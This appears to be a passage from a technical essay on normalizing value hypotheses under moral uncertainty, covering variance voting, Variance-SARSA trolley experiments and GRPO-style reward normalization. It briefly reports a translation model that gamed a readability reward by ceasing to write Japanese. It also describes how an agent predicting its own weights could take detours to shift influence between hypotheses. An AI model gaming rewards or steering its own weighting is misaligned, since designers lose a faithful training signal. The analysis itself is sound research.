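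For example, suppose an agent has $1,000 to divide between two causes. It has 60% credence in a hypothesis on which value is the logarithm of spending on the first cause, and 40% in one on which value is the logarithm of spending on the second. Starting from an equal split, it scales the hypotheses so that an extra dollar has the same value under each, and moves to $600 and $400. If it recalculates from each new split, it moves to $692 and $308, then to $771 and $229. After ten rounds, the second cause has about $17. Christiano concluded that the method still seemed reasonable for learning someone's values, but not for moral uncertainty.

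The same error affected his second proposal, which was to scale each function so that the gap in utility between its best policy and the agent's actual policy is 1. Improving the actual policy on some hypothesis narrows that gap, so dividing by the gap increases the hypothesis's weight. Christiano's proof that the resulting policy was unique relied on the weight falling. Armstrong separately objected that the gap cannot be 1 if one policy is best on every hypothesis.

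Measuring upward from the worst policy or a default corrects the sign, and Christiano noted that this leads to the Nash bargaining solution. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version for moral uncertainty, the agent maximizes the product of (u_i − d_i)^p_i, where u_i is the value of the chosen policy on hypothesis i, d_i is the value of the baseline, and p_i is the agent's credence in the hypothesis. If value is proportional to spending and the baseline is spending nothing, the agent with $1,000 gives $600 to one cause and $400 to the other, and has no reason to change the split afterward. But the answer can change if the agent treats two separate decisions as one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer at least one version of maximizing expected value.

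Few of these proposals use variance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention it for the Pareto frontier, and Christiano mentions it for the favourite-policy distribution. Armstrong's random dictator method uses the distance from the mean to the best, and the dollar proposal uses a slope instead of a measure of spread.

### Growing capability

Any measure over reachable states changes when the agent learns to do something new. In the running example, suppose the third outcome makes up 0.1% of reachable states, and better tools raise its share to 60%. The remaining 40% is split equally between poor and good service.

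| Share of the third outcome | σ for H1 | σ for H2 | Score of good service | Score of third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.032 | 1.80 | 3.16 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.49 | 2.25 | 0.20 |

H2's weight falls about fifteenfold, so the agent pursues the third outcome while it is hard to reach and stops pursuing it once it is easy. The weight is lowest when the share is 50%, because H2's standard deviation is largest there. At 99.9% the standard deviation is back to 0.032, and H2 would strongly influence the few decisions that could prevent the third outcome.

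In this example, the utility gap between having the third outcome and not having it stays at 1 under H2. New capabilities often increase the gap in a decision as well as the standard deviation. If they multiply the gap by a and the standard deviation by b, the hypothesis's influence on that decision changes by a factor of a/b. If an agent becomes able to affect a thousand times as many people in every decision, both grow a thousandfold under total utilitarianism, so that theory's influence stays the same.

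They do not cancel when the new power is rare under the baseline. Suppose that on some hypothesis an agent's options are worth 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 1 and the largest gap is 2. The agent then gains the ability to produce something worth 1,000.

- If the baseline policy does this once in 10,000 times, the standard deviation rises only to about 10. Producing the new outcome is worth about 100 standard deviations more than an ordinary option, and the old choice between 1 and −1 shrinks from 2 to 0.2.
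- If the baseline policy does it half the time, the standard deviation is about 500. The new outcome is only about 2 standard deviations better than an ordinary option, and the old choice shrinks to 0.004.

A reachable-state distribution therefore restrains a powerful agent only if the baseline policy often uses the agent's power. In both cases, the hypothesis loses influence over ordinary decisions, as W would in the workshop if the agent learned to control the weather. This loss of influence, like the shifting weights that come from using current credences, is easier to defend if normalization only divides influence.

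### When new powers reverse old plans

An agent that recalculates its weights as its powers grow may abandon what it has started. Suppose H1 favours one option by Δ1 and H2 favours another by Δ2. The agent follows H2 if

σ1/σ2 > p1Δ1/(p2Δ2).

New capabilities reverse the choice when they move σ1/σ2 across this threshold. If they multiply both standard deviations by the same factor, the choice stays the same. In the running example, the threshold is 9 and the ratio falls from 15.8 to 0.8.

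Suppose the better tools are a machine that the agent must build, and building it means 100 days without good service. At first H2 determines the choice, so the agent builds the machine. Once the machine exists, H1 determines the choice, and the agent leaves it idle. The agent has then lost 100 days of good service on H1 and gained nothing on H2. If it foresees this, it has a reason to make the machine start automatically, so that it cannot change its mind later. The student who regretted becoming a doctor had a similar problem, but here the agent's own work changes the weights.

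One remedy is to measure spread once, at the start, over complete policies that include building the machine. If the baseline policy builds it half the time, the third outcome has a probability of about 30%. Good service then scores 1.89 and the third outcome 0.22, so the agent never starts building. But this works only for capabilities that the agent anticipates. If it doesn't anticipate the machine and keeps its original weights, its plans stay consistent. However, H2 still determines the choice even though it has only 10% of the credence, and the agent can now produce the third outcome at any time.

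## The agent's own behaviour as the reference distribution

An agent that keeps its original weights after its powers have grown is using spread measured over decisions it no longer faces. It could instead measure spread over the states it visits under its current policy, and update the weights as that policy changes. Ecoffet and Lehman take this approach in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, which presents the first implementation of variance voting in learning agents. They point out that earlier work on the method had not settled what the variance should be taken over when decisions come in sequence.

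### Variance over visited states

They start from action values. Q_i(s, a) is the value of action a in state s on hypothesis i, assuming that the agent then follows its current policy. That policy is the compromise between the hypotheses, not the policy that would be best on hypothesis i. With k actions in each state, and μ_i(s) as the mean of their values, the variance is

σ_i² = E_{s∼S} [ (1/k) Σ_a (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s))² ],

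where S is the distribution of states that the agent encounters under its policy. In each state the agent picks the action with the highest value of

Σ p_i (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / √(σ_i² + ε),

where ε is one millionth and prevents division by zero.

This is a form of broad normalization in which the agent's own policy determines the probability of reaching each state in which it makes a decision. Within a state, however, all actions have equal weight, including those the agent never takes.

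In an example from the slides for *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, an agent can do nothing or flip a switch. On the first hypothesis, which has 20% of the credence, doing nothing is worth 1 and flipping the switch is worth −2. On the second, which has 80%, they are worth 0 and 1. The average variances over all visited states are 4 and 1. Subtracting the means and dividing by the standard deviations gives 0.75 and −0.75 on the first hypothesis, and −0.5 and 0.5 on the second. Weighted by credence, doing nothing scores 0.15 − 0.4 = −0.25 and flipping the switch scores 0.25, so the agent flips it.

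Zero variance is less of a problem here than on a fixed data set, because it can cause trouble only if something pushes the agent into a state it does not normally visit.

### From vote budgets to variances

Ecoffet and Lehman derive the formula from a voting scheme. Each hypothesis gets the same budget to buy votes for or against actions, at the same prices, and the agent then multiplies each hypothesis's votes by its credence. They call this *proportional say*, an extension of equal say to unequal credences.

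The votes are scaled by credence because scaling the budgets instead would make the result depend on how one counts hypotheses. Suppose n votes cost n² units of budget. If deontology (rule-based moral views) has a budget of 0.4 and utilitarianism has 0.6, they can buy about 0.63 and 0.77 votes, so utilitarianism wins. If deontology is split into two versions with budgets of 0.2 each, the two together can buy about 0.89 votes, so deontology wins, although nobody's moral opinions have changed.

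In *Nash voting*, the paper's other method, a separate neural network casts votes on behalf of each hypothesis and learns to maximize value according to that hypothesis. These networks learn to vote tactically. If there is only one decision to make, each network spends its whole budget on the action its hypothesis ranks highest. The hypothesis with more credence therefore always wins, however little is at stake on it, and a compromise that no hypothesis ranks first never wins.

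Variance voting removes the tactics by requiring votes to be proportional to differences in value:

V_i(s, a) = (Q_i(s, a) − β_i(s)) / α_i.

Only β and α are left to choose. The cost of the votes in a state is the sum of their squares, and the budget for an episode of n steps is nk. Changing β_i(s) shifts the votes for all actions equally, which affects the cost but not the decision, and the cost is lowest when β_i(s) is the mean, μ_i(s). Making α_i smaller makes the votes larger, so the best choice is the smallest α_i that the budget allows. Setting the total cost equal to nk gives

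α_i² = (1/n) Σ_s (1/k) Σ_a (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s))²,

which is the average variance over the states in the episode.

This derivation depends on the cost being the sum of the squared votes, much as the geometric argument for variance depends on the metric. If the cost were the sum of the votes' absolute sizes, the same steps would give the mean absolute deviation from the median. Ecoffet and Lehman used absolute costs for their main Nash voting experiments because training was more stable.

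The derivation also assumes that the sequence of states is fixed, which the paper calls a strong simplification. In reinforcement learning, the votes determine the actions, and the actions determine which states come next.

### Variance-SARSA

Their algorithm, Variance-SARSA, trains two small neural networks for each hypothesis, one to estimate action values and the other to estimate the variance. Training repeats these steps:

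1. At the start of each episode, draw new credences at random. The networks receive the credences as inputs, so a designer can change them later without retraining the agent.
2. In each state, choose the action that wins the variance vote, or occasionally a random one. The probability of a random action starts at 10% and falls to zero.
3. For each hypothesis, move the estimate of Q_i(s, a) towards r_i(s, a, s′) + γ_i Q_i(s′, a′), where r_i is the reward on that hypothesis and a′ is the action the agent takes next.
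4. For each hypothesis, move the estimate of σ_i² towards the variance of the action values in the current state. This network receives the credences but not the state, so it learns an average over the states visited.

The third step is the standard SARSA learning rule. Q-learning, a more common rule, would replace a′ with the best action under hypothesis i. That would assume hypothesis i controls all later choices, but the other hypotheses may well outweigh it.

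Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate the difference with a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. The agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it, but it has to lie to the man's guard first. The lie is mildly bad on the deontological hypothesis, and the push is much worse. With Q-learning, the value of lying on the utilitarian hypothesis includes the benefit of a push that may never happen. The agent therefore often lied and then didn't push, which is worse on deontology than doing nothing and no better on utilitarianism. With Variance-SARSA this happened rarely, and only because of small errors in training.

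If the variances are constant, the algorithm is equivalent to ordinary SARSA with the single reward function Σ p_i r_i / σ_i, so it converges if the variances converge.

### Trolleys in a grid

The experiments use four small grids based on the trolley problem. The trolley moves one cell to the right at each step. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches the fork, the trolley takes a side track and hits one bystander. Otherwise it stays on the main track and hits X people, where X is a random number between 1 and 10. The utilitarian reward counts everyone harmed, while the deontological reward counts only harm that the agent causes.

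Ecoffet and Lehman trained each agent for 10 million steps, then mapped its choices for 300 values of X and 300 divisions of credence. They trained each variant only once and hardly tuned the settings. When the map was still changing during training, they showed the one they thought best represented the equilibrium. The experiments are therefore more useful for illustrating how the methods work than for measuring how well they perform.

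In the basic version, Nash voting followed the more probable hypothesis whatever the value of X. Variance voting diverted the trolley more readily when more people were on the main track, because σ averages over episodes with different values of X. If the agent normalized separately for each value of X, variance voting would also always follow the more probable hypothesis.

In another version, the agent could also push a large man onto the track. Under utilitarianism, pushing has a value of −1, switching −2 because two people are on the side track, and doing nothing −X. Under deontology, the values are −4, −1 and 0. Nash voting almost never chose the switch, which is second best under deontology and, when X is above 2, under utilitarianism. Variance voting chose it when the credences were fairly close. If we reduce the grid to a single choice among the three options, with X uniformly distributed,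 variance voting chooses the switch at X = 10 when the credence in utilitarianism is between about 14% and 80%.

The version that counts most against variance voting adds a "doomsday" option to the basic problem. It costs 300 on utilitarianism and 10 on deontology, so it is by far the worst option on both, and the agent never chooses it. Yet adding it made the trained agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a single choice with X uniform between 1 and 10:

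| People on the main track | Credence in utilitarianism needed to divert, without doomsday | With doomsday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 37% | 78% |

The doomsday option multiplied deontology's standard deviation by 9 and utilitarianism's by 54, so utilitarianism lost five sixths of its weight relative to deontology. The option did not affect Nash voting.

One repair is to normalize only over the Pareto frontier, which would remove doomsday just as it removes Abdullah's rat study. Ecoffet and Lehman reply that a third hypothesis with a tiny credence, under which doomsday is preferred, would bring it back. They also mention computing the variance only over actions that the policy takes, but left this for future work. Taken literally, this fails for an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, because the variance within each state would be zero.

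### A policy that never settles

The policy determines which states the agent visits, those states determine the variances, and the variances determine the policy. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which no deterministic policy is consistent with the variances it produces.

An agent starts in a hallway and enters the left or the right room, where it chooses between two actions. It gives equal credence to hypothesis L, on which the left room is better, and hypothesis R, on which the right room is better.

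| | Value on L | Value on R |
|---|---|---|
| Left room, first action | 100 | 0 |
| Left room, second action | 80 | −4 |
| Right room, first action | 0 | 100 |
| Right room, second action | −4 | 80 |

The first action is better in both rooms under both hypotheses, so the agent always takes it. In the hallway, the two directions are therefore worth 100 and 0 under L, and 0 and 100 under R, which gives a variance of 2,500 under each hypothesis.

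Suppose the current policy is to go left. The agent then visits the hallway and the left room equally often. The variance in the left room is 100 on L and 4 on R, so the averages are

σ_L² = (2,500 + 100)/2 = 1,300 and σ_R² = (2,500 + 4)/2 = 1,252.

R has the smaller variance and therefore the larger weight. Going right scores 0.7065 and going left scores 0.6934, counting only the hypothesis that favours each direction, so the agent switches to the right room. The variance is then 1,252 on L and 1,300 on R, which gives L the larger weight, so the agent switches back. Variance-SARSA alternates like this forever.

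With these numbers, the agent alternates only if its credence in L is within half a percentage point of 50%, but larger stakes inside the rooms widen the range. If the second action in the left room were worth −100 on L instead of 80, and the same were true of the right room on R, the agent would alternate at any credence in L between 31% and 69%. As with doomsday, which way the agent goes depends on an action it never takes.

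Ecoffet and Lehman's remedy is a randomized policy. If the agent goes left half the time, both variances are 1,276, the two directions have equal scores, and the agent has no reason to change. They outline, but do not test, an algorithm, Variance-PG, that gradually adjusts the probabilities of actions. They conjecture that with perfect training it would always converge to a stable equilibrium.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one policy is optimal under the weights it produces, provided there are finitely many states and actions and all hypotheses share one discount factor below 1 (ε keeps the weights continuous). The theorem does not guarantee that there is only one such policy or that training will find it.

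A small change to the example produces two stable policies. Suppose that in the left room the second action scores 4 lower on L and 20 lower on R than the first, while in the right room it scores 20 lower on L and 4 lower on R. Going left now gives L the smaller variance, which supports going left, and the same is true of R and going right. An agent with equal credences will keep whichever policy it learns first.

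None of the trolley experiments produced endless alternation between policies. Variance voting was unstable only in the problem with the guard, where the results fluctuated around an equilibrium.

### Changing the weights by changing the route

If the weights depend on which states an agent visits, its choice of route can shift influence from one hypothesis to another. Suppose an agent makes ten choices a day, and two hypotheses disagree about every one of them. Under each hypothesis, the options differ in value by 2, so the standard deviation is 1. Hypothesis A has 60% of the credence and hypothesis B has 40%, so the agent follows A.

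Now suppose the agent adds a daily detour through a state where one action scores 20 higher than the other on A and the two score equally on B. The agent always takes the better action, so the detour does no direct harm under either hypothesis. But A's average variance rises from 1 to (10 × 1 + 100)/11 = 10, and B's falls to 10/11. A's weight is now 0.6/3.16 = 0.19 and B's is 0.4/0.95 = 0.42, so the agent follows B in all ten disputed choices.

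An agent trained with Variance-SARSA has no incentive to make such a detour, because the algorithm treats the variances as constants when it estimates the value of an action. The agent could still take such a route for other reasons. The risk is greater for an agent that can predict its own future weights. Such an agent has a reason to continue the detour while B has more influence, because the detour keeps A's weight low, and a reason to avoid it while A has more influence. Ecoffet and Lehman mention a similar possibility for Nash voting, in which voters create high-stakes situations to exhaust one another's budgets, but do not investigate it.

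Freezing the variances would remove both the alternation and the incentive. The agent would then maximize one fixed reward function, and no detour could change it. But somebody has to choose when to freeze them. In the original two-room example, if the variances are frozen while the agent is going left, it will always go to the right room afterwards, and vice versa.

Frozen variances also have the same weakness as a fixed data set, because they describe behaviour that the agent may have abandoned. The candidate utility functions may then have equal say only in the agent's past decisions. A long running average is a possible compromise. In the two-room example, both variances would settle near 1,276, but the agent would still alternate between rooms.

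### Rewards standardized over a model's own answers

Language model training uses a similar calculation on a much larger scale, usually without value hypotheses. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is widely used to train models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a question, and each gets a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

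With one reward, dividing by the standard deviation changes the weights of questions instead of hypotheses. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a question, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If four are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles every advantage. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the division about triples them.

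Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticized this as a difficulty bias, because it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They pointed out that reinforcement learning usually normalizes advantages across a whole batch, which does not favour some questions over others. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), omits the division by the standard deviation and another division by the length of the answer. In their tests, Dr. GRPO kept the model's reasoning performance and made its incorrect answers much shorter. However, they removed both divisions together, and removing the division by length would be expected to shorten those answers.

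Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the effect more exactly. If p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, training without the division increases the average of p. With the division and large groups, it increases the average of 2·arcsin(√p), whose slope is

1/√(p(1 − p)).

This is the same expression as the normalized gap for a rare event. Here the event is a correct answer, and its probability comes from the model's own behaviour, so the weight changes as the model improves.

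The division gives nearly unanimous groups more influence, but does not make them the most influential overall. In the example with eight answers, the group with one correct answer produces an update about 66% as large as the evenly split group's if their directions are equally strong, compared with 44% without the division. A unanimous group produces no update. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to 215,608 mathematics problems and estimate that the division raises the share of the training signal from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. This shift can be useful. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, GRPO improved performance on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO made little progress on them.

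The division can also change where training ends up. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. In one case with groups of four, adding the division moved the predicted balance between two answers from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained model reached 0.695.

### Normalizing each reward separately

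The simplest way to apply GRPO to several rewards is to add them first and use the total, but a reward that varies more then has more influence. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98 in large groups. Standardizing each reward separately before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

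They tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese, which earned a readability score of 0.99 in their example. A separate language model preferred the GRPO-trained model's translations to the original model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 42.6% for Dr. GRPO and 68.8% for separate normalization.

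*GDPO*, published a few months later, uses the same separate normalization, then normalizes the sum across the batch. Suppose a model gives four answers to a request that requires a tool. The correctness reward is 3 or −3, and the format reward is 1 or 0.

| Answer | Correctness | Format | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, good format | 3 | 1 | 1.15 | 2 |
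| Correct, bad format | 3 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong, good format | −3 | 1 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong, bad format | −3 | 0 | −1.15 | −2 |

Correctness counts six times as much as format if the rewards are added before normalization, but the two count equally if each is normalized separately, and answers that satisfy only one requirement then tie. (The last column omits the batch step.) Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the designer cares about format.

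*GDPO* emphasizes a different problem, that adding rewards before normalizing them can give distinct results the same advantages. With two answers and two rewards of 0 or 1, the totals might be 0 and 1, or 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of about −0.71 and 0.71 (with the sample standard deviation) in both cases, although the second answer satisfied one requirement in the first case and both in the second. Normalizing each reward separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, but it does not preserve every distinction. *GDPO* claims non-zero advantages for three answers that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, but with equal weights the normalized rewards cancel exactly.

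Adding the rewards before normalizing can also magnify noise. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that when two rewards move in opposite directions, their total may hardly vary, and dividing by its small standard deviation then produces very large advantages.

The measured gains are moderate. These are averages over five training runs of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on tool use:

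| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

In the third row, the model never learned the format without division by the standard deviation, which suggests that the criticism of this division does not carry over easily to several rewards. On AIME, a mathematics competition, *GDPO* reports 29.4% accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to keep its answers short, compared with 23.1% under GRPO. Before this training, the model scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers exceeded the length limit, compared with 6.5% after GDPO. In image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) found that GDPO improved faithfulness to the prompt by 10.5% and a human-preference score by 3.5%, whereas training on either reward alone made the other worse.

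Equal variance did not give the rewards equal influence over what the models learned. In the mathematics experiments, models reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while their accuracy fell, because writing less is easier than solving problems. Reducing the length reward's weight to 0.5 hardly changed how often a larger model wrote overlong answers. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised the larger model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

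Rewards that measure nearly the same thing also increase each other's influence. By the formula in Ichihara and colleagues, if two of three normalized rewards are identical and the third is unrelated, their correlations with the advantage are 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45. This does not happen with value hypotheses, because splitting a hypothesis into two identical ones also splits its credence. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for correlations between rewards, but when GDPO has already equalized the variances across a batch, CorrGRPO's correction can simply rescale all the advantages by the same factor. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more generally that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, so conflicting preferences can still interfere with each other during training.

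These methods are meant to keep training stable and its signal informative, not to treat value hypotheses fairly. GDPO's final normalization keeps the advantages from growing as designers add rewards, and some runs failed to converge without it. In one experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, three rewards track nearly the same quality and differ mainly in how much random noise they contain. Dividing by the standard deviation is sensible there because it reduces the influence of the noisiest reward. But a value hypothesis can also have a large standard deviation because more is at stake under that hypothesis.

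The exchange rates would also be hard to defend as moral judgments. If half of a model's sixteen answers have the right format, a format error lowers an answer's format score by 2 standard deviations. If only one answer has a format error, the error lowers its score by 4.1. The same error counts about twice as much relative to correctness when the model rarely makes it, assuming that correctness varies equally in both cases. This may be an acceptable way to correct a model's remaining mistakes, but it doesn't show that format matters more when errors are rare.
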